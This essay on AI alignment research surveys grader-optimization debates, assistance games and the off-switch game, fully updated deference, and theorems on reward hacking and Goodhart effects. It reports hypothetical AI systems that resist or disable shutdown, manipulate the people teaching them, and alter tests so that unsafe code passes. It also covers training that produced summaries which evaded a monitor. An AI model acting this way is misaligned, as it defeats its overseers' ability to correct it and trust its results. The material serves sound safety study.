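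Turner has the stronger argument on this point. An agent with good values has its own reason to be careful about changing itself, whereas an actor that seeks high grades has a reason to get around the grader's precautions. But this advantage depends on the agent already having good values, so it doesn't answer Shah's question about how the agent got them.

Foster and Shah ended up with similar views. Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, though he still preferred Turner's. Both thought that being able to read an AI's reasons for proposing a plan would help a great deal. Foster would use that ability to shape the AI's values directly. Shah pointed out that people don't fully know which values they want an AI to have, and that a grader can reflect that uncertainty, for example by favouring plans that help people work out what they want. In another exchange, Turner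 said his remaining disagreement with Shah was about how hard each design would be to build. Turner thought it very hard to build a grade-seeking agent as intended and moderately hard or hard to build one that acts on values, while he took Shah to think both were hard.

Turner is therefore largely right about how an agent thinks. An agent can plan without aiming at high evaluations, and one that does aim at them needs a grader with almost no exploitable errors. The remaining dispute is mostly about giving an agent the right values, which matters more for safety, and Turner's distinction does much less to settle it.

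### Is planning too useful to give up?

Another critic read Turner as telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. The critic said this might work if planning turned out not to be useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it and AI systems didn't learn to do it internally. Otherwise, they argued, somebody has to find a way to keep the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner answered that he wanted to give up only designs that need unexploitable graders, not planning itself. He admitted that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, and said that the second boy would kill you if you gave him bad values.

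Dai raised the concern that an AI that maximizes might outcompete an equally well-resourced AI that doesn't. Turner thought the maximizer would be at a disadvantage, because it has to consider the most manipulative plans possible and then spend effort making sure they don't deceive it, while a more sensible agent never considers them. He is surely right about a search over all possible plans, though no machine could carry one out. His argument is weaker against a search that is only somewhat wider than a rival's, since considering a few more options often helps.

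Dai's second objection is harder to set aside. People are agents of the kind Turner describes and consider few plans at a time, yet they fairly often fall into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would have as many chances to talk itself into something terrible. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts. Dai thought that many of the ideas had started with somebody honestly trying to answer a hard question. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but said that this didn't affect his argument against maximizers. He was right about that, but the concession weakens the case for his alternative.

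### When there is no best plan

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock objects to maximizing over plans on the grounds that there is usually no best plan for an agent of unlimited scope, such as a robot exploring an unknown planet. His objection is unrelated to safety.

One of his examples is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose that delivery to the first office is worth 10 and delivery to the second is worth 8. The robot could also recharge its battery afterward, which is worth another 5, so delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13. Because only one copy is needed, that plan is an alternative to just delivering to the first office, and it is better. But delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 15, and a less valuable delivery with two extra errands might be worth even more. Almost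 any limited plan has a better alternative of this kind. If it is rational to adopt a plan only when no alternative is better, then it is almost never rational to adopt any plan.

Forbidding the robot to combine unrelated errands wouldn't solve this, because it should sometimes choose the combination. Pollock imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once is worth more than carrying either alone, even though it might damage the truck's springs. But the best plan is to make two trips, and that plan combines two errands with separate goals.

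The comparison would make sense for "universal" plans, which say what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence, because there is nothing left to add to them. But no real agent could construct one. An agent that considered only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$, far more than the estimated number of particles in the universe.

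Pollock also gives a puzzle with 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, which earns 100 dollars if it succeeds. Each block has a 50 per cent chance of being greasy, in which case the arm succeeds only one time in ten, and otherwise it always succeeds. The player has 300 turns and can pay a dollar between turns to look at the table. Pollock says that everyone he asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. A first push is worth 53 dollars on average ($0.55 \times 100 - 2$), while pushing again for a block known to be greasy is worth only 8. A universal plan would have to cover more than $10^{743}$ possible states of the player's knowledge. People solve the puzzle because they ignore nearly all the situations that other plans might lead to.

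Pollock accepts that small, self-contained problems can have best plans, so his argument doesn't apply to a route finder or a simple mail robot. It also depends on the agent having many different things to gain. If plans are scored only by the number of minutes until the medicine arrives, recharging a battery afterwards doesn't improve the score, so there is no endless series of better plans. The argument is therefore weakest for the single-minded maximizers that worry Yudkowsky and Turner.

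### Improving a master plan

In place of the search for a best plan, Pollock proposes that an agent keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent thinks of small changes and judges each one by the difference it makes to the whole:

$$\mathrm{MEV}(C, M) = \mathrm{EV}(M \mathbin{\Delta} C) - \mathrm{EV}(M)$$

Here $M$ is the master plan, $M \mathbin{\Delta} C$ is the master plan after change $C$, and EV is expected value. The agent makes the change if the result, which Pollock calls the marginal expected value, is positive. A change can remove plans as well as add them. A robot truck that finds a cheaper petrol station should drop its plan to fill up at the first one. Otherwise it will drive to both. The process has no end point, so the agent acts on the best master plan it has so far and keeps looking for improvements. A satisficer would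 instead keep any plan that passed its threshold.

Turner's program also improves a plan a little at a time, and neither it nor Pollock's procedure needs a best plan to exist. But an agent that works this way can still go wrong if its criterion is bad. If the criterion counts only minutes, every switch to a faster medicine plan has a positive marginal value, so Pollock's agent would adopt the false-alarm plan as soon as it thought of that plan.

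How soon that happens depends on how the agent comes up with changes. Pollock would have the agent work backwards from its goals and repair existing plans where it can, which tends to keep new plans close to familiar ones. Judging each change against the whole master plan also reveals some harms that a narrower planner would miss. If the hospital's master plan relies on ambulances getting through the city, the false alarm would disrupt them, and that loss might outweigh the minutes saved. This protects only what the agent's plans and values already include, so the agent would still give no weight to panic among strangers.

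Piecemeal improvement therefore mainly slows the problem down, unless the agent's values lead it to reject the false alarm. The delay is useful if people can inspect and reverse each change before the next, but a planner that considers thousands of changes a second would leave them very little time.

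## The case that an adequate criterion can be learned

Children never get a written list of everything people care about, yet most grow up knowing not to rescue someone from a building by blowing it up. Some researchers conclude that a machine could also learn what people value. They agree that a bad criterion makes strong planning dangerous, but they think the solution is to fix the criterion. If a planner can learn a good enough criterion, people may not need to weaken its search or stop it from acting.

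### A robot that asks first

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell would build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are. The machines would learn from people's actions as well as their words. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, Russell says that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want". A robot that understood this would have told King Midas that he probably wanted only a few objects turned to gold.

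A robot like this may not need to know the value of everything it could affect. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) considers a robot that is asked for coffee and learns from the request that coffee is worth more than it had thought. Its uncertainty about everything else doesn't matter as long as it leaves everything else unchanged. Leaving things alone is usually wise, because the world is roughly how people's choices have made it. The medicine planner could likewise avoid the false alarm without knowing how much people value calm streets. This is a good answer to the claim that a planner needs a complete criterion, at least for tasks that require few changes to the world.

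*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why an uncertain robot would let people stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes whenever the booking is worth more than zero to her. That happens 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings Alice turns down.

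In general, if $U$ is the action's value to the person, the robot gains this much by waiting for an answer:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot considering an action never has a negative incentive to let a person switch it off, provided the person chooses rationally. The incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot accepts being switched off because a rational person would do it only if the action were bad. It would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which strikes whether or not the action is good.

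The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob estimates the booking's value at between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

### When people give the wrong answer

A gain of half a point is easily lost. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth

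$$0.9(1-\epsilon) \times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

Once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking. With the wider range from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives $18 - 26\epsilon$, and Rob should keep asking until nearly a third of Alice's answers are misleading.

Whether Rob asks therefore depends on its prior, or what it believes about Alice before she answers. Neth points out that specifying the right prior is presumably as hard as specifying the right criterion, the problem Russell's proposal was meant to avoid. A planner with a strange prior might be confident enough to carry out a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. Neth accepts that an uncertain AI might defer to people most of the time, but argues that this isn't enough to call it provably beneficial.

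Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that a robot shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also found that if designers make a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it defers more readily but is less useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from, and a general planner has an enormous number.

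*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person can see everything relevant and finds that an AI then has new reasons to disable its off switch. For example, a planner that has just detected a flooded road may predict that a dispatcher who doesn't know about the flood will mistakenly reject its detour.

A planner could also influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observes that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent learning new values already has others. Its existing values may make it reluctant to learn, or lead it to manipulate the process. For example, Rob might describe the hotel in a way that makes Alice say yes. Armstrong finds a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different possible goals, as Russell's would, but warns that such a design may be too restrictive.

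*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats uncertainty as only one of several requirements for AI safety and models shutdown as a special case of Russell's approach. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. The design should also keep the robot's preferences about its work separate from its preferences about being shut down.

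### When the planner has learned enough

Another objection applies even if people always answer correctly. Yudkowsky's side of the dispute sets it out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose an AI has two theories of what people want and thinks them equally likely. The best outcome under the correct theory is worth 100, and whatever is best under one theory is worthless under the other. People know which theory is right but are less capable than the AI. With made-up figures, its options look like this:

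| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue one theory | 50 |
| Divide its efforts between the two | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the work to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which theory is right, then pursue it | 95 |

The AI lets people switch it off when the last option is unavailable. Adding that option gives it a reason to resist now, because it can foresee that it will learn more later.

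Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the correct theory by watching people. But the AI shuts down only because it expects people to act on that theory, and if they do, it can learn the theory by watching them.

Resisting shutdown would do no harm if the AI ended up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI with the wrong goal. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. It asks, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about what people wanted, but only about the colour.

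Russell and Yudkowsky both responded to that article. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out every better one. He thought that if the AI's final goal was slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. He added that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission to keep observing unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless.

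Yudkowsky replied that the AI can stop learning without becoming certain of anything. It stops when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and then acts on an average of the theories that remain. He expects that average, for any learning rule people currently know how to state, to be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect learning rule would produce an AI that people could trust, but it still wouldn't let them correct it.

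Astral Codex Ten suggests that the main question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. On that reading, uncertainty protects people only while the AI still has something to learn from them. After that, their safety depends on whether the learning rule led the AI to an adequate criterion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limit of their model, which assumes that the person at the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide what to do.

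Still, the objection doesn't show that every small error leads to conflict. Arbital allows that an AI might not fight if its best outcome was also people's best outcome, or if it would lose more by fighting than it would gain. Yudkowsky also agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. Russell compared writing such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. People would have far less to get right, though it could still be very hard.

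### What language models know

Researchers also don't know where uncertainty about what humans want would fit into the way they train modern neural networks. Russell answered that this is a problem for deep learning (training networks with many layers), not for AI in general. But language models have learned a great deal about what people want just by training on human text.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote the paper with Gillen) bases an argument on this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). In a 2017 talk, Soares had called a scene from the film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett, writing when GPT-4 was new, did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task, because GPT-4 already generally did what people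 meant.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask which outcomes are good, so developers could ask a later model the same question and use its answers as the criterion they put into an AI. This is a stronger claim than that GPT-4 understands human values, because an AI could understand them and still lie about them or say nothing. Having such a criterion would not make an AI care about it.

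The criterion would then be the "entire human morality" that Yudkowsky demanded in the essay on the burning building, or at least a rough copy of one. Nobody would have to write it out, because a short instruction to consult the model would be enough. Barnett thinks the model's judgments need only be about as good as an ordinary person's. Yudkowsky asked in the essay for the judgments the user would make, and Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand a much higher standard now.

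Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar argument as part of a wider case against the view that AI systems will seize power. In an example Thorstad takes from Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Thorstad answers that a system that advanced need not have such a primitive understanding of its instructions. Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly worded goals.

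Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, asking it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad describes GPT-4o as "far from the best model", and OpenAI released it in May 2024, about two years before the paper. If an old model can identify the problem with the plan, newer ones presumably can too.

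But GPT-4o only had to judge a plan that Thorstad had described to it. It did not have to search for a cure, and it would not have been rewarded for a bad plan. Its refusal is good evidence that it could identify what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long research project.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader case for optimism in a November 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Byrnes, who was much more pessimistic, responded to parts of it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The essay argues that AI systems are "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having those numbers is very far from understanding what they do.

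### Predicting values and being moved by them

Yudkowsky responded to Barnett that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was making it want those things. MIRI's research agenda had already used contraception to illustrate this difference. People can learn that evolution favoured sex because it led to reproduction and still use contraceptives without feeling they have done something wrong.

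Barnett had accepted this distinction in the original post. He claimed that MIRI had once expected both stating a good criterion and getting an AI to pursue it to be difficult, and that language models had made the first easier. A planner's safety depends more on whether having an easily available criterion also makes it easier to get an AI to pursue it.

One commenter on Barnett's post objected that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good is also very short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a person on the telephone would be slower than the AI and would lack most of the context for its decisions. A language model built into the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happens. That is an advantage, but developers would still have to build the AI so that the model's answers determine what the AI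 does.

Yudkowsky also argued that such a model's training data lacks the unusual goals he would most want to give a powerful AI, such as accepting correction, having little impact and optimizing gently. His reason was that people don't have these goals themselves. Another commenter thought the data did include them, because people talk about them.

Other commenters questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4's ethical behaviour could be fake, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalizes naturally, as other properties of these models do. This is a reasonable reading of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, but those conversations may be unable to settle the question, since the two schoolchildren in Turner's parable also behave alike until one becomes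 clever enough to see how the grading works.

Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. Kovarik questioned whether a powerful AI would care robustly. To do so, it would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much greater optimization pressure.

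### Knowing, acting and scoring

A planner with a learned criterion must know what people value and act on that knowledge, and its criterion must score plans correctly, even plans unlike any encountered before. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

The evidence is strongest that models can learn what people want. Language models can already explain what is wrong with the false alarm or the cancer trials. Some uncertainty remains because people disagree with one another and are inconsistent themselves. Astral Codex Ten's writer spent a day writing and rewriting an article while frowning and cursing at the keyboard, and asks whether this reveals a preference for spending the day that way. Learning what a person wants requires choosing which of their conflicting wishes to count, and more data won't necessarily settle that choice.

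Developers have a practical way to turn a language model's knowledge into a criterion. Stephen McAleese, another commenter, pointed out that they can build a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs during training, from a copy of the language model. The reward model should then start with all of the language model's knowledge. But an AI trained to earn high scores from it may still learn to do whatever earns them, even if that isn't what the developers want.

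The 2025 loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is evidence about how a model acts. A model that can hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary could presumably also explain why it shouldn't judge applicants by nationality. The experiment was small, but it shows that a model's knowledge may do little to protect people if training rewards something else.

The same experiment also shows how scoring can fail, because the monitor missed those hints. Training had favoured summaries that got past the monitor and still earned a reward, so they were not a random sample of what a model might write. A planner that searches hard for high scores puts the same kind of selection pressure on its criterion, which is why Turner doubts that anyone will build a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor.

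Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could build a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. A model that fails this test may still judge ordinary plans well. But people who try to trick a model search for inputs it misjudges, and a planner may do the same without intending to.

In the medicine example, suppose a language model scores every plan and rejects the false alarm. A stronger search might find a sixth plan, in which the planner persuades the city to hold an emergency drill that clears the main road just as the van sets off. The drill would be lawful, nobody would panic, and the city might benefit from the practice. But the drill would also delay an ambulance on a side street. A good judge might notice the ambulance, but to reject the plan it has to predict the plan's effects correctly as well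 as share people's values.

An ordinary person could overlook the ambulance too, so Barnett's human-level standard is enough only for plans that an ordinary person could judge. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that current language models can't evaluate a superintelligence's plans. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for planners that propose plans people could have thought of themselves. Asking a language model to judge those plans is much better than counting minutes.

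Language models might also help with Russell's proposal. Neth worried that nobody could specify a sensible prior over human preferences, and a model trained on human text is a plausible source of one. It would give almost no weight to the theory that people want the universe filled with paperclips, and could flag anything unusual, such as an emergency drill, for the planner to ask about. But the planner will ask only where the model's uncertainty is high. If it avoids uncertain plans and searches widely for high scores among the rest, it will tend to find plans that the model scores too high with high confidence, and it won't ask about those.

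## How far an imperfect criterion fails under strong optimization

A planner that searches widely tends to choose overrated plans, but an overrated plan may still be better than anything a weaker search would have found. Whether stronger optimization helps or harms depends on the kind of error in the criterion, and researchers have proved results for several kinds.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

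Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both vary from plan to plan in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. If the error is unrelated to the true value, then on average half of what lifts a plan's score above the ordinary is real and half is luck. The table gives the average true value of the highest-scoring plan, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan:

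| Plans compared | Truly best plan | Top-scoring plan, normal errors | Top-scoring plan, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With normal errors, the highest-scoring of a million plans scores about 6.9, but its true value is only 3.4. This plan is still far better than the highest-scoring of ten.

The last column uses errors that exceed any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. One plan in a hundred then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. Among a million plans, the largest error is typically over 1,000 while the best true value is about 5, so the error alone determines which plan is chosen, and the planner would have done better choosing from only ten plans.

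Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of qualifying plans falls back to that of an ordinary plan as the planner demands higher scores. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

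KL penalties, which keep language models close to a base policy, also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. With the errors in the last column, a planner could raise the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. That would add at least 10 to the average score while diverging from the base policy by less than 0.0002 nats. The planner would behave like the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000, so the average true value would barely change.

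Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out whether real criteria have such errors. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched directly for texts with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging, but nobody can check all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

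Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on true value. Suppose a criterion makes mistakes only about ordinary plans, those whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all others correctly. Its errors on ordinary plans are normally distributed, with twice the standard deviation of true value, and average zero at every level of true value. About one ordinary plan in 500 will score more than 6 standard deviations above the average true value by luck, while only about one plan in a billion is truly that good. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on true value, so their reassuring theorem may not apply to the reward models they tested.

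### When every error is small

None of this matters if the criterion is never far wrong. Let $V(\pi)$ be a plan's true value, $C(\pi)$ its score and $\varepsilon$ the largest error for any plan the planner could choose. If $\hat\pi$ is the plan with the top score and $\pi^{*}$ is the truly best plan, then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; C(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; C(\pi^{*}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(\pi^{*}) - 2\varepsilon$$

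The outer steps use the limit on errors, and the middle step uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ has the top score. If no score is off by more than one point, the planner loses at most two points, even if it compares every possible plan. So not every imperfection becomes dangerous under enough optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that some research on robust planning starts from such a limit.

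The difficulty is showing that the limit holds for every available plan. Suppose people check 10,000 randomly chosen plans and find every error within the limit. That result would be unsurprising even if as many as three in every 10,000 plans broke the limit. A planner that compares a million plans of the same kind might then meet 300 that break it, and it would favour those the criterion overrates. A planner that searches more widely than the testers did will also consider other kinds of plan, about which the tests give little information. A small average error in testing is even weaker evidence, because an average can hide a few enormous mistakes.

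The world model has to meet a similar standard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies cases in which a world model ranks one policy above another but the true order is the reverse. It proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large set of policies, but that limiting the model's errors also limits the size of the reversals.

Suppose the model's probabilities for any single step are off by at most one in a thousand, and each step is worth between 0 and 1. If a planner looks about 10 steps ahead, one plan cannot beat another by more than about 0.09 in the model and also lose to it by more than about 0.09 in reality, out of a possible 10. If the planner looks about 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 9 out of a possible 100, so it rises from about 1 per cent of the maximum to 9 per cent. These limits are guaranteed only if the model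 is this accurate in every situation and for every action, including those that nobody has tried.

### Goods that the criterion omits

Leaving a good out of the criterion can cause errors that grow as the planner optimizes. Suppose a hospital divides 100 staff hours a day between delivering medicines and caring for patients, and each doubling of either adds one point of true value. A planner scored only on delivery hours will keep moving staff to deliveries:

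| Delivery hours | Care hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 10.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

At first the planner does some good, because the hospital had too few people on deliveries. The last step improves its score by only 1 per cent but lowers true value by 6.6 points, and true value falls without limit as care approaches zero.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a planner whose criterion includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, when all of these attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the planner could improve its score by reducing that attribute further.

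This need not leave people worse off. If a law required 20 hours of patient care, the hospital's planner would stop at the third row, where true value is the same as at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value can fall below any given level if some omitted attribute can go low enough and if pushing the world far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can be enough to meet the second condition.

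They illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. People care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. But the criterion includes only two of them. Whichever two it includes, true value eventually falls below its starting level.

In the model, omitting a good from the criterion is dangerous when that good competes for the same resources as the goods the criterion includes. For a planner with a narrow task and a fixed budget, people might be able to list the main competing goods and set a minimum for each. But a general planner can find new ways to turn one thing into another, so goods that did not compete before may start to.

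Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies:

- The planner could leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain, so the criterion would not need to be complete. But the planner would need some way to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.
- People could revise the criterion as the world changes. If it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time, and the planner wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, each step improves true value. The hospital could review its staffing every week, for example, and add patient care to the criterion once the two kinds of work were evenly staffed.

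Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible outcome in their model. But a planner that wasted resources could do great damage before the first review, and in the worst case people should switch it off immediately. The planner also has to let people change its criterion.

### Proxies that nobody can exploit

A stricter approach is to look for a proxy that no amount of optimization can turn against people. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if moving to a policy with a higher score never lowers true value. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so it is a plan with contingencies.)

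Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is twice as good. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. It still scores the attic alone the same as the bedroom and kitchen together, but a tie doesn't count as a reversal.

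But this protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The proxy would score the two equally if the second policy always cleaned both rooms. Instead it scores them 1 and 0.9, while their true values are 1 and 1.8, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

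Skalse and colleagues prove that if a planner can choose from all randomized policies, a proxy that distinguishes between any policies is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true value does. The same holds even if the planner can choose only from policies that score nearly as high as possible, or only from those that are nearly deterministic.

Earlier work shows that some useful unhackable proxy exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in the proof and finds that world models have no matching guarantee, even for finite lists.

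Skalse and colleagues suggest that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. But their definition of hackability doesn't depend on how large a reversal is or whether the planner would ever encounter it, so this result supports the claim that a planner needs a complete criterion less than it seems to. A proxy whose errors never exceed one point will usually be hackable, yet the plan that maximizes it will be at most two points worse than the best plan.

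The definition also counts a proxy as hackable if it gives a low score to an excellent policy, such as one by which a dishwashing robot would solve climate change, even though the robot's missing that policy is no cause for concern. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement for unhackability "clearly too restrictive". The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect guarantee, but it is weak evidence that a particular planner will do serious harm.

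### Two baselines for catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves results about consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how they came about. Its definition of serious harm starts from two ways of being uninformed.

One baseline is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people value. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. Marklund and colleagues call this baseline the contemporary value because it represents how things stand before anyone deploys a capable AI.

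The other baseline, which Marklund and colleagues call the primordial value, is the best expected result of pursuing a goal chosen without that knowledge. They expect it to be close to zero, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, and far below the contemporary value. For example, a superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly and maximizes the output of an untrained network might rearrange everything it can reach into a form that happens to score well. The result would probably look nothing like the world people know.

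Under their definition, a catastrophe is an expected result below a safety threshold that lies between the two baselines. If the threshold is near the contemporary value, a modest loss compared with having no AI counts as a catastrophe, but if it is near the primordial value, only a much worse result counts. The theorems therefore don't distinguish human extinction from much smaller harms, such as an electricity company having a very bad year.

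In one example, an AI maintains the software that runs an electricity company's power grid. Its criterion is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a huge blackout. An AI that made random changes would be much safer because it would struggle to get any of them accepted.

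Marklund and colleagues accept that people can correct any particular mistake of this kind once they find it, but they argue that there are too many possible mistakes to rule them all out in advance.

### How much a safe criterion must contain

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about people's values that a criterion must contain if a planner that fully optimizes it is to stay above the threshold:

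$$I(V; C) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d(s \,\|\, b), \qquad d(s \,\|\, b) = s \log_2 \frac{s}{b} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-b}$$

Here $I(V;C)$ is the information, in bits, that the criterion $C$ contains about true value $V$. The safety threshold is $s$, and $b$ is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the results that contribute to it. The function $d$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities $s$ and $b$.

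The remaining quantity, $p$, is attainability. A planner with full knowledge of its world has some best chance of bringing about a given outcome. Each outcome has an average of this chance over all the possible worlds, and $p$ is the highest of these averages.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a wrong-goal baseline $b$ of 0.01, $d$ is about 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, a safe criterion needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Any fixed-length message or dataset that people build the criterion from has to be at least this long, whether they write the criterion by hand or train a network on their choices.

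Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and has the same small, independent chance $b$ of being safe. Each also has a chance $p$ of being attainable. Suppose each outcome is placed at random into one of $1/p$ groups, and only the members of one randomly drawn group are attainable. If $p$ is one in a billion, there are a billion groups.

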